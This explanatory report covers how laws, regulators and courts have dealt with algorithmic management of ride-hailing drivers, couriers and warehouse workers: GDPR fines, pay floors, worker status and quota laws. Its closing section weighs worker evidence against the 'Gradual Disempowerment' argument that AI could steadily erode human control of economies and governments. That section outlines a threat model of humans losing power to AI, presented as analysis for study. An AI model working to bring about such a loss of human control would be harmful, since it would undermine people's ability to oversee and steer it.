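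The drivers thus won a right to explanations, which they could use to contest a deactivation, but this right did not itself reopen an account. In October 2023 another Dutch court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions on two of the drivers, and set the accumulated penalties at €584,000. Under Dutch law such penalties go to the people who won the original order, so the two drivers had a claim to the money. The penalties were for disobeying a court, and other deactivated drivers gained nothing from them.

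The rulings also had little visible effect on pay. Uber was introducing dynamic pay in Britain at the time and continued without publishing the formula. A court can order a company to give an explanation to the people who sued, but the company can withhold it from everyone else until they sue too.

### What regulators won

Regulators can act for a whole workforce. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, €2.6 million, and a few weeks later it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. The authority found that the companies had not properly told couriers how software scored them and assigned work. Foodinho also had no procedure for couriers to have a person review the software's decisions. The authority ordered both companies to correct these failures.

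Foodinho did not do so fully. In October 2022 a 26-year-old Glovo courier died in a road accident in Florence, and the company's system then sent him a message saying his account was closed because he had broken its terms. The authority opened a new investigation and found that Foodinho still lacked safeguards for its automated decisions. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million, told it to rewrite its deactivation messages and banned it from using couriers' face scans. Data protection authorities can fine companies and order changes, but they cannot award damages, so couriers who had lost income would still have had to sue.

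The largest case so far began when 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch data protection authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had also failed to inform drivers properly about these automatic decisions.

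The Dutch privacy regulator announced Uber's fine of nearly €825 million in August 2026. It was the second-largest ever under the GDPR, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Rijo puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, or roughly a week's revenue, while the legal maximum was 4 per cent. The same group of drivers had already prompted Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million over Uber's handling of their data.

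Uber has stopped the practice, so drivers who joined later may be safer from it. A driver whom the software shut out in 2018 waited eight years for a regulator to announce that this was illegal, and there is still no final judgment because Uber has appealed. The fine would go to the state, and neither the Board's summary nor Rijo mentions reopened accounts or back pay.

### A directive that most countries have not adopted

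The Platform Work Directive might spare workers some of these lawsuits, but few countries had adopted it in time. On 1 December 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Three days later, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) added Lithuania. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

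The delay matters because a directive binds governments and, unlike the GDPR, generally gives a courier no claim against a private company until national law does. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and last year judges fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Trade unions also warn that some governments plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

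It is therefore too early to say whether the directive works. Because adoption is uneven, researchers can compare the same platforms in countries with and without the new rules. If deactivations fall in Italy, or platforms reverse more of them there, and neither changes in Germany, the directive would be a plausible cause.

Workers outside the platforms are waiting for the Quality Jobs Act, an EU law that the European Commission is still preparing. Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management* reports that in December 2025 the Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask for rules covering all workers. It also wanted only humans to make decisions that affect workers. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside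 subjects such as heat at work and subcontracting.

*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, cautions that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several laws. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that publication was expected on 15 December and that unions were already asking the Commission to rework the text. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, so an Amazon picker is unlikely to benefit for several years.

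### What does a take rate tell a driver?

Some disclosure rules concern only money. Colorado requires ride-hailing companies to show the passenger's payment and the driver's earnings after every trip, while Uber gives its British drivers a weekly average of the share of fares it keeps. The British figure is of limited use, but even a rough average would have corrected Colorado drivers' large overestimates of Uber's share.

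But a take rate describes how two parties divide a fare, and drivers live on what they earn in an hour. In this invented example, a driver works 40 hours in each of two weeks:

| | Passengers pay | Driver gets | Take rate | Driver's pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1,000 | £750 | 25% | £18.75 |
| Week 2 | £800 | £640 | 20% | £16.00 |

The driver earns £2.75 an hour less because there was less work, even though Uber's share has fallen. In the Oxford audit, British drivers' hourly pay also fell while Uber's average share stayed the same, so a driver who watched only that average would have missed the main loss.

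Colorado's rule is better for spotting individual trips on which the company keeps at least half the fare. Drivers there can also compare trips with one another without first filing data requests. But they learn the split only after the trip, too late to turn it down, and they cannot see what Uber would have offered somebody else for the same journey. Drivers could better judge whether the job is worth doing from an hourly figure that counted waiting time, though each would have to deduct fuel and other costs.

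Control over the disclosure also differs. Colorado's legislature decided what drivers there must see, whereas Uber chose to disclose the British average and decided how to calculate it. Uber could drop that average, as it dropped passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports in 2023.

### Does a human reviewer make a difference?

A few places let workers challenge a deactivation under laws other than data protection law. Since January 2025, Seattle has required app companies to have a person review every deactivation and, except in serious cases, to give 14 days' notice. But until June 2027 the city's labour office can check only whether a company followed the procedure, so a company that carefully documents an unfair decision faces little risk of enforcement. Since February 2025, Australian platform workers who have worked regularly for at least six months can take a deactivation to the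 Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. It can order the platform to reopen the account and make up lost pay, which is much more than the Amsterdam drivers obtained.

Figures on how often reviews succeed are scarce. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that platforms deactivate many people by mistake, but the figures are self-reported, and workers may not have known whether software or a person had deactivated them. The figures also don't show how long the cleared workers waited or whether anyone paid them for the lost time.

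Even an exact reversal rate would be hard to interpret. Take the invented platform from earlier, where 100 of 10,000 couriers cheat and the software flags 90 of them, along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. Suppose the platform blocks everyone the software flags and then reviews every case. Careful reviewers clear 80 per cent of the honest couriers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the cheats. Hasty reviewers clear 10 per cent of both. The table also shows what happens with better software, which flags only 0.2 per cent of honest couriers:

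| Honest couriers flagged | Reviewers | Share of blocks reversed | Honest couriers still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | Careful | 58% | 40 |
| 198 | Hasty | 10% | 178 |
| 20 | Careful | 23% | 4 |
| 20 | Hasty | 10% | 18 |

A platform that reverses 10 per cent of its blocks could be treating either 18 or 178 honest couriers unfairly. A high reversal rate can mean that the reviewers are good or that the software is bad. To distinguish these possibilities, an outside panel would have to re-examine a random sample of blocks with the full evidence, including those the couriers never appealed.

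Hasty review is also much cheaper. Spending ten minutes on each of the 288 flagged couriers in the first two rows would take 48 hours of staff time, while spending half a minute on each would take less than two and a half hours. The directive tries to counter this by requiring platforms to employ enough reviewers, train them, give them authority to overrule the software and protect them from punishment for doing so. These requirements address the weakness that the Amsterdam court found in Kraków. Inspectors will need to see how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the software, because a company can easily write authority into a job description without letting reviewers use it.

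Many couriers also cannot afford to wait for a review. A courier who earns €500 a week and gets an account back after two weeks has lost €1,000, unless the platform makes up the pay. Reviewing deactivations also does not protect workers who take risks to avoid being deactivated. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

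A right to review also requires a decision to review. Wang describes freelancers on online marketplaces whose invitations gradually stop over a period of months. The cause could be a lower ranking, a bad review, fewer clients or a change in their own profile, but the freelancers see only the lack of work. Wang proposes that platforms keep dated records linking changes in ranking to the work available at the time. Without such records, a platform could halve a worker's income and never make a decision that the worker could contest.

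### Information and power

Supporters of these rights argue that every other protection depends on them. A union cannot bargain over a bonus rule it has never seen, and an inspector cannot enforce minimum pay without records of how long people worked. Workers who appeal a deactivation without knowing the accusation can only guess at what to rebut. Uber drivers' experience supports this argument. Without data from access requests, they would have had only anecdotes to set against the company's averages in the dispute over dynamic pay.

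Unions can sometimes challenge an algorithm successfully without knowing exactly how it works, as a case from Bologna shows. In 2020 a court there ruled that Deliveroo's booking system was unlawful because it penalised couriers for missing shifts even when they were ill or on strike. Deliveroo had not disclosed exactly how its algorithm worked, and this counted against it. Under discrimination law, once the unions had shown that the system probably put some couriers at a disadvantage, the company had to prove otherwise. The court awarded the unions €50,000, though Deliveroo had already abandoned the system by then.

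Critics reply that informing workers leaves the company in charge. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. A platform could truthfully tell couriers that it cuts their fees whenever enough of them are waiting, and they could only accept this or leave. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before the company installs it have no real influence over it. They want collective bargaining over how such systems are introduced and designed, as well as independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems.

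Disclosure can make workers easier to direct. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation of Manhattan drivers, the drivers rejected far fewer of the platform's offers once they knew its rules. That is good for drivers if the offers are good, but it would also let a platform get more obedience without paying for it.

The critics are right that information alone is not enough to protect workers, but most of the successes began with someone obtaining it. The cases differed in who received the information and what they could do with it. The Amsterdam drivers got explanations but still worked under the same management. Colorado's union took its figures to legislators, who changed the law, but only to require more information. An Australian tribunal that hears the reasons for a deactivation can order the platform to reopen the account, and the platform must comply.

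## Do pay floors, employment status and limits on quotas protect workers?

Some laws, such as minimum pay rates, limit what a company can do with its software whether or not workers understand it. New York's pay rules seem to have raised couriers' hourly pay considerably, but the best study of Seattle's rule found no gain in regular couriers' monthly earnings. Companies responded by restricting logins, adding fees and making it harder to tip. Workers have often waited years to benefit from laws that grant employment rights. No published study appears to have measured whether limits on warehouse quotas prevent injuries.

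### New York's drivers and the lockouts

In December 2018 New York became the first American city to adopt minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers. According to *Regulating TNCs* (2019), the rule aimed to ensure drivers earned $17.22 an hour after expenses. The city considered this equivalent to its $15 minimum wage for employees, because drivers pay extra payroll taxes and get no paid leave. Uber warned that fares would rise more than necessary.

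New York City sets minimum driver pay for each trip, based on miles and minutes. To cover waiting time, it divides these amounts by the utilisation rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), a trip is worth $20 by distance and time alone, but the company must pay $40 if drivers carry passengers half the time. Companies can therefore lower the minimum by keeping drivers busier, and the Commission expected them to do this by taking on fewer new drivers.

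Instead, the Commission says, Uber and Lyft kept adding drivers and, in 2019 and 2024, locked out people who were already working. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours and carries passengers for five. If the app logs the driver out for two of the waiting hours, utilisation rises from 50 to 63 per cent, but the driver spends just as long on the street and earns no more. In practice, drivers also lost trips they would have got while locked out.

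The formula also gave companies a strong reason to lock drivers out when utilisation was close to a threshold. As long as the industry's utilisation was at least 53 per cent over a year, companies could divide by 58 per cent. If it fell below 53 per cent, they had to use the actual figure for the next year, which would have raised minimum pay by more than 9 per cent. The companies blamed the rules for the lockouts, but the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) replied at a public hearing that nothing in its rules required them. Both had a point, since the formula rewarded lockouts and the companies chose to use them.

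Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) reports that the Commission changed the rules that June. Companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before barring them for a day. Drivers who have logged in can keep working for 16 hours, with exceptions for misconduct and for the city's limits on driving time. The Commission also fixed the utilisation rate at 53.3 per cent for the time part of the formula and will change it only after public consultation. Minimum pay rose by about 5 per cent, less than the Commission had first proposed. The smaller raise followed resistance from the companies, according to the title of Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*.

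A fixed rate removes the cliff but also the reward for keeping drivers busy. If utilisation fell to 45 per cent, the minimum for each trip would stay the same until the Commission acted, so drivers would earn about 16 per cent less per logged-in hour.

Companies in New York must now pay drivers a minimum of about $29 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles, 26 per cent more than in 2019. This minimum applies to each trip, so drivers' hourly earnings also depend on how many trips they get. The Commission says it has not seen sufficient evidence of the harm that companies predicted, but it did not compare New York with a city without such a rule.

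### New York's couriers

New York City has enforced a separate minimum pay rate for restaurant couriers since December 2023. The rate is now $22.13 an hour before tips, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*. The rule makes it expensive for apps to keep many couriers waiting, and the apps soon kept fewer. The department's figures show that couriers' weekly hours waiting for orders fell from 912,000 in early 2023 to 560,000 a year later, while their weekly hours on deliveries rose from 787,000 to 908,000.

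Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows* (2024) reports that hourly earnings, including tips, rose by 64 per cent, from $11.72 to $19.26, while some workers lost hours. If those rates apply to the same two quarters, couriers' combined earnings rose by 42 per cent, from about $20 million to $28 million a week. Part of the hourly gain came from cutting couriers' waiting time. Those who could no longer log in may have earned less than before.

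In the week that enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved the option to tip to a screen that customers saw only after delivery. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker* (2026), tips on the two apps fell by over $550 million but held steady on rival apps that had not changed their screens. Since the rivals' couriers worked in the same city under the same law, this is good evidence that the redesign caused most of the loss.

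Since January 2026, New York City has required restaurant delivery apps to let customers tip before or during checkout. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reports in *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) that average tips rose within four weeks from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery, still below the $3.66 average before the redesign. The department notes that the apps have at times suggested smaller tips in New York than elsewhere.

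By July 2026 couriers earned $27.32 an hour including tips, compared with $10.48 in December 2023. The figures come from records that companies must submit, so they do not depend on who volunteers for a survey. The report does not adjust them for inflation or compare New York with another city, but other causes probably don't explain the whole rise, because it is so large and the law required most of it.

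### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

Seattle's law took effect in January 2024 and sets a minimum payment for each delivery. In the first year, the minimum was 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that was higher. A courier had to receive at least $11.76 for a 20-minute, four-mile delivery. Paid time starts when the courier accepts an order, so waiting for the next one is unpaid.

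In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) used records from Gridwise, an app drivers and couriers use to track their earnings across platforms. They compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, from August 2023 to July 2024. Their main results cover people who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month before the law, 377 in Seattle and 908 elsewhere. Pay and deliveries had followed similar trends in the two groups until the law took effect.

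| Regular Seattle couriers | Before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Monthly deliveries, among those still working | 106 | −26% |
| Total monthly earnings | $1,072 | No gain after the first month |

Pay per delivery rose by 34 per cent, but couriers made 26 per cent fewer deliveries, so their total pay from deliveries barely changed. The researchers found no evidence that couriers worked fewer hours, though the estimates were imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data were more detailed, the wait between deliveries grew by about five minutes and couriers drove further to reach the next order.

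The researchers think newcomers are an important part of the explanation. Suppose ten couriers share 30 orders an hour at $7 each, so each courier earns $21 an hour. The city then raises pay to $10 per order, and customers cut back to 25 orders an hour. Each courier now earns $25 an hour, which attracts two more couriers. The group earns $250 an hour instead of $210, but twelve people now share it, so the average drops back to about $21. In such a market, the law creates work for newcomers without raising the hourly earnings of those already there.

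The evidence on newcomers is weaker than the evidence on earnings. Within three months, couriers who started after the law were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, a larger share than newcomers made elsewhere. But relative to each market's size before the law, newcomers made almost the same number of deliveries in both places. Their share was larger in Seattle mainly because existing couriers were making fewer deliveries. Falling demand could therefore explain more of the result than the researchers' account suggests.

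Companies' decisions also contributed. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to each Seattle order, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped customers from tipping at checkout. An and colleagues calculate that monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had stayed the same. They suggest that platforms may have removed the tipping option partly to turn drivers against the law and get it repealed. If so, the law's long-term effect could be better than the effect they measured in the first six months.

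The city's own figures are more favourable. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (April 2026) analysed records on all 92,801 people who worked for the five largest platforms in the law's first 18 months. They earned an average of $15.98 an hour after expenses and before tips, with waiting time included in the hours. The report compares this with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because tips have fallen from almost half of couriers' earnings to about 14 per cent.

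GeekWire reports that the city considers the Gridwise sample unreliable because it covers about 4 per cent of the workforce and over-represents people who work a lot. This is a good reason not to apply the result to occasional couriers, for whom An and colleagues found a small gain that could have been chance. The objection is weaker for regular couriers, because the study compares Gridwise users in Seattle with Gridwise users elsewhere. The city cannot make that kind of comparison because it has records only from after the law took effect.

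### Did prices, demand and flexibility suffer?

Companies argue that pay floors raise prices, reduce orders and take away workers' freedom to work at any time. They are right about prices in Seattle. DoorDash told GeekWire that Seattle's delivery fees are the highest of any American city and over 3.5 times as high as those in similar cities such as Denver. The law does not require any fee, but companies that must pay workers more have to charge someone more or accept lower profits.

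The fall in demand is harder to measure. Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, cites company figures showing a 30 per cent drop in Uber Eats orders in the first few weeks. DoorDash has since spoken of nearly a million lost orders, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. The city replies that weekly orders grew by 3.2 per cent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. But both periods came after the law, so orders could have recovered a little and still been well below their earlier level. The Gridwise data also show a lasting drop in deliveries compared with the rest of the state.

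In New York, customers now place 3.3 million restaurant orders a week, 700,000 more than when enforcement began. The market has grown under the pay floor, though it may have grown more slowly than it would have without it. For ride-hailing, An and colleagues cite an earlier study of New York's rule, which implies that a 10 per cent rise in fares reduces trips by about 7 per cent. Passengers would then spend slightly more in total, so drivers could gain. Two of the study's three authors had evaluated the rule for the city before it took effect.

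On flexibility, Streetsblog NYC (2025) quotes the economist James Parrott, one of those two authors, who points out that couriers' average hours hardly changed after New York introduced its pay minimum. Average hours are a poor test of flexibility, because they exclude couriers who can no longer log in, and a courier who still works 20 hours may have lost the choice of which 20. The fall in waiting hours and the lockouts of drivers suggest that some people lost flexibility.

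Seattle's law instead gives couriers a right of access to the apps and protects them from penalties for refusing offers. This preserves flexibility but makes it harder for companies to limit the number of couriers, so a higher rate can lead to longer waits for work. An and colleagues conclude that a pay floor raises individual earnings only if something restricts entry and demand does not fall too much. New York's apps restricted entry themselves, which may be why couriers' hourly pay rose there. Cities could also pay for waiting time directly and let workers or their union negotiate how the apps share out the available hours.

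Platforms sometimes set their own pay floors. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied Lyft's and found that drivers benefited while demand grew and the company earned no less. It suggests that such guarantees could replace legal minimums. Lyft's guarantee may well help drivers while it lasts, but the company can withdraw it if it stops being profitable, which is when drivers would need it most. Some of the extra driving may also have come from people who switched from Uber. If so, a floor that covered every company would bring a smaller gain.

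### Worker, employee or contractor?

A court or legislature can also change workers' legal status, which brings a set of rights at once. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed, with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The court also upheld the tribunal's view that time spent waiting for trips counts as working time.

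A month later Uber announced holiday pay, pensions and a guaranteed minimum wage for its British drivers. But it excluded waiting time from the minimum, arguing that drivers can wait on several apps at once. The Supreme Court had accepted that using several apps might matter in other circumstances, so the issue remained open to dispute.

The definition of working time largely determines whether the minimum wage has any effect. In the year after dynamic pay began, drivers in the Oxford audit earned about £36 an hour before costs by Uber's definition and £19 by the tribunal's. If costs took half, they would have been left with £18 by Uber's definition, well above the minimum wage of £10.42 that applied from April 2023, but only £9.50 by the tribunal's. Drivers' new status gave them holiday pay but did not prevent Uber from introducing dynamic pay. No study has isolated the ruling's effect on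 their total income.

Other companies used their contracts to avoid the same outcome. Deliveroo's contract lets couriers send a substitute, a right the company widened while a union was seeking recognition. Few couriers used a substitute, but the Supreme Court relied on this right in 2023 when it decided that they were not legally entitled to union recognition.

Spain went further. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a Glovo courier was an employee, and the "Rider Law", in force since August 2021, presumes that food couriers are employees of the platform. Deliveroo left the country in November 2021. Uber Eats first hired couriers through outside fleets, then went back to self-employed couriers, complaining that Glovo had an unfair advantage.

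Glovo had redesigned its app to give couriers more control over when they worked and what they charged, and argued this made them genuinely self-employed. Labour inspectors disagreed and imposed fines and back payments of over €200 million. Spain also made it a crime to keep using false self-employment after an official order to stop. In December 2024, the day before its founder was due to appear in a criminal investigation, Glovo announced it would employ its couriers. It made the change during 2025, almost four years after the law took effect.

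The law eventually brought Glovo's couriers employment contracts, with sick pay and social insurance. It is less clear whether they earn more, or how many couriers lost work when Deliveroo left and Glovo started hiring couriers as employees. Researchers could compare couriers' incomes and accident rates before and after Glovo's switch with those in a country where it kept couriers self-employed, but no such study seems to have appeared.

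Workers can also gain enforceable rights without changing their status. In Washington State, ride-hailing drivers who successfully challenge a deactivation can claim their average daily earnings for the time they lost, with 12 per cent interest. If the company does not provide earnings records, the driver gets $200 a day, so withholding the data can cost it money. *FareShare* (2025) reports that drivers have recovered about $3.5 million. This is direct evidence that money reached workers, but it does not show how many drivers were unfairly deactivated and never made a claim.

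### Do quota laws slow the work down?

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quota is and what happens if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

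None of these laws sets a maximum rate. A warehouse could keep a rate of 300 items an hour and comply by not counting workers' toilet breaks. That would still help someone who now runs to the toilet and back, but would not reduce how often a picker has to bend and reach.

In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. The state counted 59,017 violations over about five months, at $100 each. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and judges workers partly by comparing them with colleagues. The state replied that the law was meant to prevent this kind of system, because workers cannot know in advance how fast they have to work. The fine equaled about five minutes of Amazon's revenue that year and did not require the company to slow the pace of work.

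Amazon's recorded injuries fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, but those national figures cannot show what the quota laws contributed. Because states adopted the laws in different years, a better study could compare injuries at similar warehouses before and after each law and check whether they fell more than in states without one. Employers already file the necessary injury records. To find out whether the pace of work had changed, researchers would also need the rates that companies enforced.

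France tried to limit the monitoring that makes quotas possible. In December 2023 its data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), it objected to keeping detailed records on every worker for 31 days and to three measures taken from workers' scanners. One flagged workers who stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that such haste causes mistakes. The other two recorded pauses of ten minutes or more and pauses of one to ten minutes.

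Amazon appealed. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of rulings by European courts, reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three measures lawful in December 2025. The court upheld the objection to storing the data for 31 days but cut the fine to €15 million.

According to the trade news site PPC Land, the judges thought the ten-minute threshold was proportionate because it ignored shorter pauses, and they understood the third measure as covering only the moments around scheduled breaks. The authority had described that measure as a way to record even very short interruptions at any time. The court also noted that the 1.25-second alert does not make anyone work faster. Because it warns against excessive speed, it could discourage the batch scanning that some American stowers use to improve their numbers.

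French pickers may therefore benefit from the limit on how long Amazon keeps their records, since a supervisor will find it harder to bring up a bad morning from three weeks ago. But Amazon can still measure the pauses and set demanding targets. Neither the authority nor the court checked whether the case changed workers' pace, stress or injuries.

### What China has proposed

On 8 October 2026 China's labour ministry published draft rules for platform workers and invited comments until 8 November. Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) says the rules would cover people whom a company manages but who do not fully meet the legal test for employment. About 84 million people in China do platform-based and similar new kinds of work. As ministerial rules, they would rank below a law passed by the legislature.

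The 54 articles of China's draft rules for gig workers deal with pay, working hours, intensity of work, rest, severe weather and collective bargaining, according to China Economic Review's *China unveils first nationwide protections for gig workers* (2026). They would also limit decisions made by algorithms. Tang's *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (2026) adds that the draft aims to secure minimum pay and curb arbitrary fines, which have been among couriers' main complaints.

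People's Daily's *Draft steps to better protect gig workers* (2026) reports that the draft rules would apply to outsourcing companies as well as platforms. Chinese platforms hire many couriers through agencies, so this could close a loophole. But a limit on working hours would do little for a courier who uses two apps unless somebody adds up the hours on both. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressure and enforcement problems could limit the rules' effect.

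### How strong is the evidence for each protection?

The table starts with Seattle's rule because researchers measured its effect with a better comparison than they had for the other protections, although the benefit they measured was small.

| Protection | How companies adjusted | Measured result for workers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle's minimum per delivery | Added fees, moved tipping to after delivery | Higher pay per delivery, fewer deliveries, no lasting gain in regular couriers' monthly earnings | Strong for the first six months: similar couriers elsewhere in the state |
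| New York's hourly minimum for couriers | Cut waiting hours, made tipping harder | Much higher hourly pay, fewer total hours at first | Moderate: complete company records, but no comparison city |
| Compensation for deactivated drivers in Washington State | Not measured | About $3.5 million recovered | Moderate: shows payments, but not how many drivers missed out |
| New York's minimum per ride | Locked drivers out of the apps | Higher minimum for each trip, effect on hourly earnings uncertain | Limited: no comparison city in the regulator's assessment |
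| Worker status for Uber's British drivers | Left waiting time out of the minimum wage | Holiday pay and pensions, effect on total income unknown | Weak: pay audit without a comparison group |
| Spain's Rider Law | Left the country, used outside fleets or resisted for years | Employment contracts, effect on earnings unknown | Weak: no comparative study |
| American warehouse quota laws | Amazon denied having fixed quotas | Fines for missing notices, effect on injuries unknown | None on injuries |
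| French limits on warehouse monitoring | Amazon appealed and kept the three measures | Shorter storage of data, effect on pace and injuries unknown | None on working conditions |
| China's draft rules | Not yet in force | None yet | None |

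## How far does this evidence carry over to a wider loss of human control to AI?

When Uber Eats and DoorDash moved their tipping screens, New York's couriers could turn to a city government with the power to overrule both companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly weaken governments' reasons to use such power on people's behalf. The studies of drivers, couriers and warehouse workers can test some steps of this argument.

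### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work, which they think may matter even more. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, so most people have money to spend and businesses have reason to make what those people want.

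AI could reduce this dependence. If machines do most of the work, less income goes to workers, and governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Machine security forces would also have no soldiers who might refuse an order. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not, so the handover could continue even if many of the people involved disliked it.

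The pressures then reinforce one another. A company that saves money by replacing people can spend some of the savings on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Remedies such as state support for everyone whose job has disappeared can also backfire, because people come to depend on a state that depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

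"Gradual Disempowerment" asks whether people would notice a loss of human control and coordinate to stop it, and answers, "Not necessarily." The main reason it gives is that coordination is hard when the tools people would use, such as laws and public opinion, are under the same pressure. It also argues that people might not notice their influence over the economy shrinking, because they could be getting richer at the same time.

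### Noticing, understanding, coordinating and holding on

None of the worker studies was designed to test this hypothesis, so applying their findings to it is an inference beyond their conclusions.

Drivers and couriers knew that software assigned their jobs, and Uber's British drivers suspected that Uber was taking a larger cut within months of the switch to dynamic pay. This is strong evidence that people notice software that manages them when it affects their earnings. But researchers mostly recruited people who already knew that an app managed them, so they could hardly have found workers who hadn't noticed.

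The evidence is weaker for slow changes. Uber announced dynamic pay, so drivers could compare before and after a known date. But Chinese couriers' delivery deadlines shrank by 22 minutes over about two years. If they shrank steadily, a courier who stayed for half a year would have seen a cut of only five or six minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people in armed forces might likewise not detect small losses of control until they have already given up authority. It suggests looking for these losses with studies that follow a system over time.

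The evidence on understanding favours the hypothesis fairly strongly, because workers at many companies and in many countries struggled to understand the systems that managed them. Drivers in Colorado greatly overestimated Uber's share of fares, and British drivers could not work out how that share varied until researchers pooled their records. This lack of understanding slowed workers down but did not always stop them from winning, as the Bologna case against Deliveroo showed.

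Workers have often protested together, in dozens of countries, but fewer than one in ten of the drivers and couriers in the ILO's surveys had ever joined in. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that people stay passive, but it gives much less support to the claim that they can act together in large numbers.

This bears on the main sociological criticism of the hypothesis. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance that could slow or reverse the process. He expects AI to set people whose livelihoods depend on it against people it has displaced. His examples of resistance range from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. He also thinks today's displaced workers,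 many of them highly skilled, may be better at organising than earlier ones.

The worker cases support Jedlička's prediction that people will resist. They also suggest that resistance might stay small because changes in the software rarely hurt everyone. Shipt's new formula raised pay for some shoppers and cut it for others, and free login suited occasional couriers better than full-time ones. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

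Workers found it hardest to keep a gain when they faced the company alone. Platforms closed the loopholes that workers exploited, and Chinese couriers who got a pay cut reversed still had contracts that allowed another. Gains lasted better when a public authority could respond to the company's countermeasures. New York City's tipping rule, for example, reversed part of couriers' losses, though it came just over two years after the apps changed their screens. Such a rule is the kind of restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the hypothesis. But few studies have followed a gain for several years, so the evidence for this step is weaker than for the other three.

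### Can drivers still stop the work?

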